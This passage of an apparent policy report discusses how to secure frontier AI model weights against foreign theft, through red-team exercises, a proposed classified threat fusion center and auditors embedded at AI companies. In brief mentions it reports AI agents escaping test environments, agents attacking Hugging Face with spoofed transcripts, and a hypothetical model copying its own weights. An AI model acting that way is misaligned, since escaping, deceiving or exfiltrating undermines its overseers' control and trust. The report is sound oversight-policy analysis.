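Using zero-days in an exercise creates a conflict for the agencies. If the NSA uses a secret flaw and the company then repairs it, the agency may lose a tool it wanted for spying abroad. If the NSA hides the flaw from the company, the company cannot fix a weakness that the exercise exposed. The agencies could avoid the problem by telling the testers to assume they already have a foothold in the network, then checking how far they get. This would still test the most important defenses without using up any secret flaws.

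The exercises would be better at ruling out claims of SL5 security than at confirming them. A successful attack would give a company strong evidence of what to fix, but a failed one would be much weaker evidence of safety, because a foreign service can spend years on an operation that the US team attempts in weeks.

### Government-run development

The most far-reaching proposals would have the government develop the most capable models itself or take control of the companies that do. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed something milder in November 2024. It recommended an AI program modeled on the Manhattan Project but envisioned contracts with private companies rather than a takeover.

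The security case for a government project is strong. Officials could require clearances from everyone involved, keep the work on classified networks and post armed guards. They could act on intelligence about a spy without first deciding what to tell a private company. The project would not need to offer its models to the public, so the weights could stay on an isolated network. The government would also have a stronger incentive than companies to pay for security, because it answers for harm to the whole country and would have no US competitor. A single project could also pool chips and researchers now divided among companies, which might make up for some of the time lost to security.

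The government would own the data centers that IFP proposes, and public-private partnerships would run them, roughly as contractors run the Energy Department's national laboratories. A company might be able to keep control of its research and use a government site only for its most sensitive models.

The most serious objection to going as far as a government project is that it would concentrate power. Whoever controlled the executive branch would also control the country's most capable AI, and the secrecy that kept out spies would also keep out journalists, outside researchers and most members of Congress. Competing companies are an imperfect check on power, but they give employees somewhere else to work and the public more than one source of information. The White House has already kept its framework for testing models secret, and it could keep far more secret about a government project.

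Nationalization would probably slow down science too. Zelikow and colleagues point out that the best AI researchers come from many countries, and that enough of them must believe their work makes more than one nation safer. Many could not get a US security clearance, and others would not want one. Zelikow and colleagues also doubt that government revenue could replace the private money now going into AI. Their warning against relying too heavily on nationalization is well supported on talent and money, but weaker on security, because companies have not shown that they can stop an operation that a foreign state treats as a top priority.

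Critics also object that one project would give spies a single target, which is only partly right. Suppose five companies hold models of similar ability, and each has an independent 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. The chance that spies get at least one model is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A single project with a 20% risk would be safer on this measure, despite being easier to find. But one break-in could then reveal everything the country knew about building AI, and one act of sabotage could stop all the work.

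Official secrecy has also failed. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union from a remote, guarded Manhattan Project laboratory. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen background-check records covering about 21.5 million people. Those records contained personal details that help a foreign intelligence service recruit or blackmail someone. A large program to vet AI researchers would create more such records.

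### Disclosure rules or guarded sites

People often disagree about how closely to guard AI companies because they disagree about what a stolen model could do. Mitch and colleagues conclude that strict government standards may be warranted if frontier AI could cause catastrophes, and that lighter arrangements may be enough if the danger is smaller. They quote Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who called such fears "preposterously ridiculous". They also acknowledge that AI, unlike nuclear energy, has little precedent to show how a company's security failure could seriously harm society.

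Disclosure is the lightest form of regulation. For example, a law that California's governor signed in September 2025 requires large developers to publish how they protect the weights of unreleased models. Rules like this leave engineers free to choose the best defense, and they cost small companies less than inspections would. Customers, investors and journalists can press a company to follow the practices it publishes. Banerjee and Aarne similarly prefer clear voluntary standards to mandatory audits because these standards let companies match their protections to their own risks.

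But disclosure is particularly weak against theft by states, because the details outsiders need to judge a defense are often the ones that would help a spy get past it, as with the caveats Anthropic withheld from its August 2026 risk report. A company's public embarrassment also does not deter a foreign intelligence service. Disclosure can reveal that a developer is making no serious effort, but outsiders cannot use it to confirm that a serious effort is enough.

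Supporters of stronger protection often compare AI companies to nuclear sites, where the government requires guards, vetting and regular tests. The comparison is useful for vetting, since nuclear operators have long screened civilian staff, but less useful for physical defenses. A nuclear plant can count and weigh its uranium and will eventually notice if some is missing, whereas a thief who copies weights leaves the originals in place. An AI company also serves customers from the machines that hold the weights, while a nuclear plant's customers have no connection to the reactor. Controlling outgoing data therefore matters more at an AI company than physical barriers do, although SL5 requires both.

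Mitch and colleagues recommend requirements in proportion to risk. Many models are already public and others will be out of date within months, so treating every model like nuclear material would be excessive. Their enforced-standards option could include tiers based on the computation used to train a model. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, so it could choose a secure site in time. However, computation is a crude measure of danger, and better training methods can produce a dangerous model with less of it.

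The NSA's hacking benchmark measures danger more directly than planned computation does, but it requires a working model, which could already be stolen. The two measures could be combined, so that planned computation determines where a model is trained and the benchmark result later determines whether its weights must stay there. Developers would then have to accept SL5 restrictions on some models that turned out to be harmless, but the dangerous ones would be behind strong defenses from the first day of training.

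## The proposed center for sharing classified threat information

No publicly known body regularly passes classified warnings about foreign spies to all the frontier developers. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center to fill this gap. Intelligence agencies use "fusion" to mean combining fragments of information from many sources into one picture. Hersman works at the research organization GovAI and used to direct the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon office that counters weapons of mass destruction.

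### What the center would do

The proposal appeared in July 2026, a month after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 model. Hersman calls that episode a "pickup game" in which officials and companies invented the rules as they went. The center would have standing procedures, cleared staff and secure rooms. Its main tasks would be to:

- pass classified and company-sensitive information between agencies and developers every day
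- assess what hostile groups could do with AI, especially in making chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- test frontier models with the help of classified knowledge
- receive companies' reports of dangerous behavior by users
- judge whether releasing certain scientific data would help weapon makers
- relay warnings during a crisis

Companies would report patterns of suspicious behavior, high-risk prompts and the answers, findings about what a model can do, and evidence of foreign targeting or misuse. They would withhold proprietary information and logs that identify users. The two kinds of information are hard to separate in practice. For example, the fact that a new training method makes a model much better at virology is both a finding about what the model can do and a trade secret.

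Developers see things that agencies miss. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), Anthropic's own monitoring detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its model for a large espionage campaign, which the company disclosed in November 2025. For protecting model weights, evidence of foreign targeting is the most useful item on the list. A company that receives two job applications with the same false work history may not consider it important, but analysts who see the same history at a second company can check it against intelligence from abroad.

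In return, a firewall would stop officials from using shared information for punitive regulation or law enforcement. Without one, a company that reported a dangerous capability might give the government grounds to block its product. Hersman doesn't specify how broad the firewall would be. A firewall that blocked only action against the reporting company would be easy to defend. If it also protected users, the center could identify someone trying to build a biological weapon and be unable to tell the FBI.

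The center would begin with biological risks and then expand. Hersman reasons that cyberattacks are common and companies already have ways to share information about them, whereas biological misuse is rare and much of the relevant intelligence is highly classified. Starting with biology is less helpful for protecting model weights, since stealing them involves hacking and espionage, but the center's cleared staff and secure rooms could handle a warning about spies from the first day. Hersman suggests creating the center as part of the security partnerships that the June memorandum ordered within 120 days, and those partnerships already cover theft.

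The proposed center is modeled on the National Counterterrorism Center, which Congress wrote into law in 2004 after the September 11 attacks showed how poorly agencies shared information. Its analysts come from several agencies and work under written rules on information about Americans. Hersman wants the new center to combine the NSA's technical intelligence with the CIA's analysis in the same way. Companies would help govern the new center and lend it staff, whereas the counterterrorism center belongs entirely to the government. An employee on loan from one developer might see intelligence about a rival, so the center would need strict rules on conflicts of interest. The proposal leaves open which agency would house the center.

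### Lighter proposals and a delayed plan

*After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes making the Office of the Director of National Intelligence a "federal fusion point". The office would collect classified intelligence, and CAISI would contribute what it learns from companies and outside testers. The hub would mainly serve government agencies, but separate channels would send versions of the information to industry at suitable levels of classification. The plan is quicker to start because it needs no new institution. But the office announced plans in 2025 to cut its staff sharply and absorb its separate centers on biosecurity and cyber threats, so it may lack the staff to run the hub.

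The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University favors building on what exists, and suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, act as a contact point for the security agencies. It also points out that even when the agencies' intelligence is too sensitive to share, they can teach companies how they run their own secure facilities. That advice is useful against any attacker, but it doesn't include warnings of specific attacks.

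CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) proposes putting CAISI in charge of AI risks across the government. It also recommends that officials plan for mandatory information sharing in case voluntary sharing fails. None of the other proposals covers what to do if companies stop cooperating.

The government has its own plan for an information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, for AI. Existing ISACs let companies in one sector, such as banking or energy, exchange information about attacks. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for one that would cover AI security across all critical infrastructure. Cybersecurity Dive noted that it would be the first ISAC not tied to a single sector. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that a draft memo on the center was circulating among agencies, with several options still open and no timeline, according to Cybersecurity Dive.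 The center was not known to have launched by early December.

Part of the delay may reflect doubt about whether AI needs a new center. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using existing ISACs, though IT-ISAC is one of them and has an interest in the answer. CISA's weakened position probably adds to the delay. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA was missing from public discussions of the task force. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) says an August report called for making AI a critical infrastructure sector with CISA as its lead agency, which would give developers access to more federal services.

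The June order on model testing also created a different body, a clearinghouse that opened in July 2026. AI developers and providers of essential services use it to share information about software flaws that AI has found (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). In Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), experts said that the government had oversold the clearinghouse, but that it could help organizations decide which flaws to patch first. Patching helps AI developers too, but the clearinghouse is not designed to warn them about foreign spies.

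| Body | Who would run it | Main content | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion center (Hersman) | Agencies and companies together | Classified threats, starting with biology | Proposal |
| Fusion point (Rosen and Covino) | Director of National Intelligence, with CAISI | AI risks, mainly for agencies | Proposal |
| Industry contact point (CSET) | Frontier Model Forum | Cyber threats and good practice | Proposal |
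| AI-ISAC | Department of Homeland Security | AI security threats across infrastructure | Planned, no known launch |
| Clearinghouse | Treasury, with other agencies | Software flaws found by AI | Operating since July |

### How a warning gets stuck

Suppose the NSA intercepts a message on a Wednesday. In it, a foreign intelligence officer tells a colleague that their service has a working login from a cooling contractor at a US developer's data center and will use it the following Tuesday.

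The NSA classifies its report as top secret because only a few people knew the plan, so a leak would show the foreign service which of its channels the Americans are reading. A US company counts as a "US person" under privacy rules, so the report sent to other agencies mentions only "a US technology company". An official who wants the name has to request it and explain why, which takes until Friday.

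The official then looks for someone at the company to warn, but the head of security has no clearance. The only cleared employee handles government sales in Washington and cannot read the access logs. That employee hears the warning in a secure room, leaves without notes, and may not repeat it to the head of security.

Suppose that on Monday, officials approve an unclassified summary warning that foreign intelligence services may try to reach AI companies through their suppliers. The security team already assumed this, and the summary leaves out the contractor, the login and the date. Nobody changes anything, and the attackers log in on Tuesday.

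A useful summary could have been just as short, such as "Suspend remote access for the cooling contractor." This would reveal the target of the attack but not how the NSA learned of it. The foreign intelligence service would notice that its login had stopped working and might suspect a leak, but the company could disguise the reason by resetting every contractor's password at once.

A fusion center could shorten each step. Its analysts could write the shareable version alongside the secret report, and each developer could keep a cleared member of its security team on call. Someone in government would still have to decide whether protecting the source matters more than protecting the company, but with a center, that person would be more likely to know what the company could lose.

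### Clearances, one-time briefings and tear lines

A security clearance is the government's permission to see classified information. An agency has to sponsor the applicant, and investigators then examine finances, criminal history, foreign contacts and other possible sources of pressure. This process can take months. Cleared people still see only what they need for their work. The most sensitive intelligence is kept in separate compartments with their own access lists, and people may discuss it only in protected rooms. A developer that wanted to store such material would need an approved facility as well as cleared staff.

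One-time briefings, or "read-ons", are faster. An official tells one person about one matter after that person signs a nondisclosure agreement. Hersman would use them to supplement a small core of cleared experts. But a person who cannot tell colleagues may be unable to act. In the example, a read-on would have helped only if the recipient could personally suspend the contractor's account. Developers should therefore choose people for clearances by what they can do in an emergency, and an engineer who controls access to the weights may be a better choice than a vice president.

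A "tear line" separates the secret part of an intelligence report from a summary that officials can share more widely. The name comes from paper reports with a lower part that readers could tear off. Hersman also wants the classification of secret details to be lowered on a fixed schedule. This suits cyber intelligence, because the address of an attacker's server may be useless after a few weeks.

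Agencies have struggled with such summaries for years. An older review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs, found that agencies did not consistently meet companies' expectations on cybersecurity, although companies generally met the agencies' expectations. One reason, Biesecker reported in Defense Daily, was that officials were restricted in what they could share. In 2023, GAO reported that CISA and others planned to make it easier to release the unclassified parts of threat information held in classified systems. A new center would have the same problem unless its analysts had authority to approve tear lines themselves.

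Employing staff who are not US citizens complicates the sharing of classified information with developers. Normally only citizens can hold a clearance, though agencies can grant limited access to a foreigner with rare expertise. Frontier developers recruit worldwide, so some of the people best placed to stop a theft are ineligible for clearance. Hersman concludes that spreading sensitive information widely inside the companies is neither realistic nor appropriate. A cleared engineer may therefore have to order an urgent change without telling a foreign manager why.

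Vetting matters even for employees who will never see classified information, because anyone with access to the model weights could copy them. US investigators often cannot interview the old neighbors or confirm the records of someone who grew up in China or Russia, and relatives there may be vulnerable to threats. But missing information is not evidence of disloyalty. If officials tell a company only that they have concerns, it may quietly move the employee to other work, and the employee may never learn of the suspicion or get a chance to answer it.

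US law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, and suspicion based on origin can do damage. In 2022, for example, the Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage, after critics said it treated researchers of Chinese descent as suspects. Technical controls avoid much of this problem. The two-person rule in the NSA's 2024 guidance, for example, applies equally to employees of every nationality.

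### Legal obstacles and proposed remedies

**Domestic limits on intelligence agencies.** The law that created the CIA bars it from internal security work. The NSA generally needs a court order to wiretap someone inside the United States, and agencies may keep information about US persons only under rules that the attorney general has approved. Hersman proposes keeping the center out of both intelligence collection and law enforcement, so that it only analyzes what others have lawfully obtained. That restriction is sound for most of the center's work but awkward in espionage cases. If analysts learn that an engineer is passing files to a foreign intelligence officer, they need a lawful way to bring in the FBI, and companies will want to know in advance when analysts can do that.

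The supply of intelligence is also legally uncertain. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad with the help of US companies. It expired earlier in 2026, but the program can continue until its last court certification ends in March 2027, according to *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026).

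**Privacy of users' data.** The Stored Communications Act limits what companies that handle the public's messages may voluntarily give the government, with exceptions such as emergencies that threaten life. How the act applies to chatbot conversations is less clear. Hersman proposes that companies share dangerous prompts without logs that identify users. But a prompt can still identify its writer, for example by mentioning an employer or a street. Leaving out the writer's identity also often deprives an agency of the information it most needs.

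The center could give companies patterns to look for in their own records instead of collecting data from them. Less private data would then reach the government. However, if officials direct a search, a court may treat the company as the government's agent and apply the constitutional limits on government searches.

**Antitrust law.** Competitors who meet to exchange information can appear to be colluding. The risk is small when they compare the addresses of malicious servers, and larger when they discuss release dates or which customers to refuse. Hersman cites a 2014 policy statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission as a precedent for well-designed sharing. Companies could also send anonymized data to the center, which would combine it so that no company saw a rival's records. But there are so few frontier developers that a company could often guess which rival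 a report came from. A policy statement also does not prevent private lawsuits, so companies would probably want protection written into law.

Export controls cover technical knowledge as well as goods, and giving controlled knowledge to a foreign colleague inside the United States can count as an export. Permanent residents are exempt from that rule, even though they normally cannot hold clearances. Some information about nuclear weapons is classified as soon as anyone works it out, even at a private company. A developer whose model produces useful weapons instructions may therefore risk penalties by circulating the finding, and Hersman warns that this makes it safer to stay silent. The center could specify who may receive such findings and how, but Congress may have to change the law. A safe harbor, which protects those who follow set steps from penalties, would be easiest to justify for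 reports that go only to the center.

**Liability.** Lawyers reportedly advised one frontier developer against helping the government assess chemical, biological and nuclear risks because of possible liability and regulation, according to CNAS. A company that reports a danger and releases the model anyway has created evidence that it knew about the danger. It may also look more dangerous than a rival that says nothing. Hersman proposes a safe harbor for companies that share information in good faith. To encourage reports without protecting careless companies, the safe harbor should block lawsuits over the act of reporting but not over the harm itself.

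### The sharing law that keeps expiring

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (known as CISA 2015, but separate from the agency CISA) already provides part of the needed protection. It shields companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with each other or the government, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Companies must first remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat. The law also contains part of the firewall that the fusion center would need. It bars agencies from using the reports to regulate a company's lawful activities but allows prosecutors to use them for certain crimes, including espionage.

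The law would still fit the center badly. It covers cyber threats, so it would not protect a company that reported a user's questions about making a pathogen, the kind of threat Hersman wants to begin with. Its liability protection for reports to the government generally depends on sending them through the Department of Homeland Security, and it does not let the president choose the NSA as another entry point. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI needs but that the law would benefit from mentioning distillation attacks.

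CISA 2015 has also lapsed repeatedly since September 2025, as Congress has renewed it through short extensions with gaps between them. After the first lapse, some companies said they would keep sharing while others would not commit to it, according to Threat Beat (2026). As of December 8, 2026, the law was due to expire again on December 11. A House bill to fund the government until March 19 would extend it again, Matishak reported.

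Most of those involved want a long renewal. The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for one, and banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last through 2035, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long renewal and wants an amendment that would stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Democrats take over the committee in January 2027, which makes a long renewal more likely.

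The harm so far seems moderate. Daniel had not seen "too much change" in sharing but thought the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers. Frontier developers are newcomers to this kind of exchange, and their lawyers could reasonably hesitate to build a reporting system that depends on a law that may lapse within weeks.

### Civil-liberties objections

Companies that share information voluntarily can give the government material that it would otherwise need a warrant to get. People tell chatbots about their health, politics and private fears, and a user has no say when a company decides that a conversation looks dangerous. Because the center's work would be classified, most users would never learn that it had received their conversations.

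Even an accurate filter would mostly flag innocent people. If it checked 1 billion conversations a day and wrongly flagged one in a million, it would flag 1,000 harmless conversations a day, or 365,000 a year. Even if it also caught 100 people a year who were planning an attack, more than 99.9% of the flagged conversations would be harmless. Many would come from biology students, novelists and worried parents. Human reviewers could remove most of these before anything left the company, but more strangers would then read private conversations.

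The history of the proposed model adds to the concern. In 2012 the attorney general let the National Counterterrorism Center keep certain information about Americans with no known link to terrorism for up to five years, up from 180 days. The same year, a Senate investigation of the state and local fusion centers set up after September 11 found that much of their reporting was poor or unrelated to terrorism, and that some of it endangered civil liberties. In both cases, officials gathered or kept more information than their security purpose required, even though that purpose was sincere.

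Oversight rules depend on the bodies that enforce them. In January 2025, President Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programs, and left it without a quorum. A firewall that rests on an executive order would be just as easy to remove. Writing it into law, with an independent inspector and a right to sue, would make it much harder to ignore.

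Paul's objection also applies to the center, whether or not one supports his blockade. Officials who meet developers every week could suggest that a model stop discussing an embarrassing subject. A company might comply without being ordered to, because the government buys its products and can restrict them. CSET supports sharing intelligence but warns that too much government secrecy about AI could breed mistrust and misunderstanding abroad. Foreign customers may avoid a US model if they think their questions could end up with the CIA.

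These objections are strongest against collecting users' prompts, which the biological work would require, and much weaker against warning a company that a spy has a contractor's login, which requires no information about users. A center that began with threats to model weights could therefore start with far less private data than the one Hersman proposes. Employees would still need protection, because a file on a suspected insider can end that person's career. Employees under suspicion should at least be able to ask an independent reviewer to check the evidence, even if they cannot see all of it.

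## Proposals to place auditors inside AI companies

A company could receive every warning from the proposed fusion center and still leave a contractor's login open for months without any official noticing. Wasil and colleagues recommended in 2024 that the government place auditors inside companies whose AI has major implications for national security. The auditors would have privileged access to security information, regularly attend company meetings and interview staff. The paper's fictional account of a weights theft mentions a variant, then under early discussion, in which people from the intelligence community would work directly with developers to protect the weights.

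The recommendation is only a few sentences long. It does not specify which agency would employ the auditors or what they could do about a problem they found. It cites the resident inspectors at US nuclear power plants as a model.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses US nuclear power plants and has stationed its own inspectors at them since the late 1970s. Before that, inspectors traveled from five regional offices and spent about a quarter of their time on site, according to *Is It Working*, an early GAO review. The NRC began a trial of resident inspectors in 1974, and its commissioners approved the program after studying the trial in 1977.

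Each nuclear plant now has at least two resident inspectors, and the NRC has about 150 in all, including some at fuel facilities and construction sites. They visit control rooms, read the operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and check that the plant has fixed earlier problems. After an accident or malfunction, they give the agency its first assessment. Workers can take concerns about management directly to the inspectors or submit them anonymously (NRC, 2013). The inspectors are federal employees, and the agency publishes their assessments every quarter, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*.

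Several rules keep inspectors independent of the people they watch. They may stay at one plant for no more than seven years, and they must disclose any earlier relationship with its staff or contractors. The NRC discourages them from socializing with plant employees. It also sends them to inspect other plants, where they may see things the local inspectors no longer notice.

A Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspector who finds a serious problem at a nuclear plant reports it to the plant's operator and to NRC managers, and the agency decides whether to take enforcement action. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gives the NRC authority to inspect, and no plant can run without an NRC license, which the agency can suspend. An inspector could follow the same daily routine at an AI company, but frontier developers need no such license, so the company would have less reason to fear the findings.

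The resident inspectors mostly watch for unsafe operation, not theft or attack. According to the NRC's *Reactor Inspection Basics*, specialists from the regional offices review plant security, and specialists of all kinds may carry out 10 to 25 routine inspections at a plant each year. The closest nuclear precedent for protecting model weights is therefore a resident who knows the site, supported by visiting security specialists.

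Inspectors can miss a problem even when they are permanently on site. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the reactor's steel lid, although the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had resident inspectors there.

### What an inspector would check

An inspector could learn a lot about the risk of theft without seeing a model's weights, because most of the evidence is in ordinary records.

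Access logs list who opened the files that hold the weights, when, and from which computer. An inspector could compare the names with the company's list of authorized people and look for former employees, staff who have changed teams, and copies made by one person where the rules require two people. If 20 of 10,000 recorded accesses were improper, a random spot check of 300 entries would miss all 20 more than half the time (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54). It would be better to have software compare every entry with the list and let the inspector investigate the exceptions.

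Logs can also be false. In August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated how AI agents at OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. A dishonest administrator could tamper with an access log, so an inspector would need a copy that the company's administrators cannot edit.

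Insider-threat reports record suspicious job applications, approaches by strangers and employees' worries about colleagues. The inspector would check what the company did about each report, how long it took and whether anyone told the FBI. An inspector at OpenAI in 2023 could have asked the FBI to check the company's conclusion that the person who hacked it was a private individual.

Limits on copying data need a practical test. The inspector could ask the security team to send a dummy file of several terabytes out of the network, first over one connection and then over ten at once, while the inspector times how long the alarm takes to reach a person.

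Visitor and supplier records show who else has access. An inspector could match every active contractor login to a current contract, and every visitor to an escort. This would find forgotten accounts but not a dishonest contractor with a valid account. The contractors who obtained an Anthropic API key in 2026 worked for Anthropic's suppliers, so their names would probably have looked normal on any list.

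An inspector could also check whether a company uses the stricter measures it claims to, such as isolated networks. A security certificate describes a company only at the time of the audit, but an inspector stationed at the company could notice when somebody relaxed a rule to meet a launch date.

### METR inside Anthropic

By contrast, the outside evaluators who began working inside AI companies in 2026 mainly study whether the models themselves behave dangerously, a concern that grew after AI agents repeatedly got out of test environments and into other organizations' systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model come too late, because a model can do harm inside the company long before release. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, added that many risks depend as much on a company's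 procedures and controls as on the model; the risk of theft does too.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on October 15, 2026 that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams, and the company encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

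METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, according to Dmytro Syzov's Ukrainian-language report for InternetUA (2026), which quotes the announcement.

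Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators' practice of stationing examiners inside the largest banks. Like those examiners, METR's staff sit in the company's offices. But bank examiners work for the government and have legal powers, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the study, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information from this study, a much broader right than redacting only the categories in the October announcement. It is unclear whether the narrower terms will apply to all of METR's later work.

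### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own program on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to assess its models' alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend), safeguards and monitoring systems. Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine human control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says it is essential that Apollo have the right to publicly explain the limits of its work.

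Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms for such an arrangement. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's alignment tests. It can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read selected internal documents. OpenAI decides whether to grant further access and approves each Transluce employee who takes part. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace.

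OpenAI receives the report before publication and can request redactions of nonpublic information. Transluce may say publicly whether these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full version. Under the same terms, the public would learn least from a security audit about unreleased models, which are often the ones most worth stealing.

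Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-level access in September. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. He thought it plausible that the pilot satisfied a weaker promise OpenAI had made at the White House.

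### The White House accord and its deadlines

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent company of xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that the companies agreed to set up:

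1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the teams' and auditors' reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems

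The accord creates no legal duty, though it allows for the possibility that the government will later turn its measures into law. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

The first deadlines were set in December, after the companies met with the administration's AI task force. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a meeting of the board committee by then. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that none of the deadlines requires the auditors to finish any work.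 A company could therefore meet the December requirement for auditors by signing a contract with one.

Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs the task force. He once headed the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the auditing of public companies, and the accord's layers closely resemble financial auditing. His current office also shares responsibility for the security partnerships in the June memorandum. He is therefore well placed to ask that the new auditors examine the security of model weights, or that agencies brief them about foreign spies. The published commitments include neither step. The auditors will report to the companies' boards, so Clayton's role does not make this an intelligence program.

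### Government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, comes closer to what Wasil and colleagues recommended because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published in the AI policy publication Transformer, the draft would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The evaluators' findings could therefore have consequences, as an NRC inspector's do.

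The draft had one Republican backer as of December 4, 2026, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it early in 2027, evaluators might not start work until the second half of 2028, and several generations of models will probably appear before then.

### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Employer | Who pays | Clearance | Subject examined | Right to publish | Power to stop anything |
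|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC resident inspectors | The NRC | Government, largely from fees on the industry | Yes | Mainly reactor safety | The NRC publishes quarterly reports | The NRC can order a shutdown |
| Wasil and colleagues' auditors | Government | Presumably government | Not specified | Safety and security | Not specified | Not specified |
| METR at Anthropic | METR | Apparently METR; Anthropic supplies equipment | None announced | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Yes, with redactions | None |
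| OpenAI's assessors | Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI supplies computing and equipment | None announced | Alignment, safeguards and monitoring | Yes, with redactions; Transluce may not publish on internal-only models | None |
| Auditors under the accord | Outside firms or nonprofits | Presumably the companies | None announced | Whether safety controls work | None promised | None; the board committee must see that problems are fixed |
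| SAFE AI Act evaluators | Government | Presumably government | Unclear | Frontier AI and its risks | Unclear | A regulator could block dangerous models |

No arrangement operating in late 2026 is publicly known to cover the theft of weights by foreign spies or to include intelligence staff. METR's mandate at Anthropic is broad enough for it to examine security, but the two assessments it published in November were about AI speeding up research. The recommendation by Wasil and colleagues is the only one in the table that is clearly meant to address foreign theft.

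The evaluators may still indirectly improve protection against theft. A model that tried to copy its own weights to an outside computer would have to get past many of the same controls as a disloyal employee. An evaluator who finds that nobody monitors a certain group of AI agents has also found a gap that a human thief could use, for example by giving one of those agents instructions.

Auditors might also do better work on model theft than on the subjects they examine now. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) warns that talk of "auditing" is premature because no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. METR was once similarly cautious about its own role, writing in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that nobody should regard it as having audited GPT-4 or Claude. Security auditors have much firmer methods. For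 example, two competent auditors would agree on whether a former employee's login still works.

Cotra proposes publishing more of the evidence, so that outsiders don't have to rely on an evaluator's judgment. This makes sense for research on how models behave, but a detailed public account of a company's security weaknesses would help thieves, so somebody has to examine them in private. The case for an embedded auditor is therefore stronger in security than in most of the work METR and the others are doing.

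### Capture by the host company

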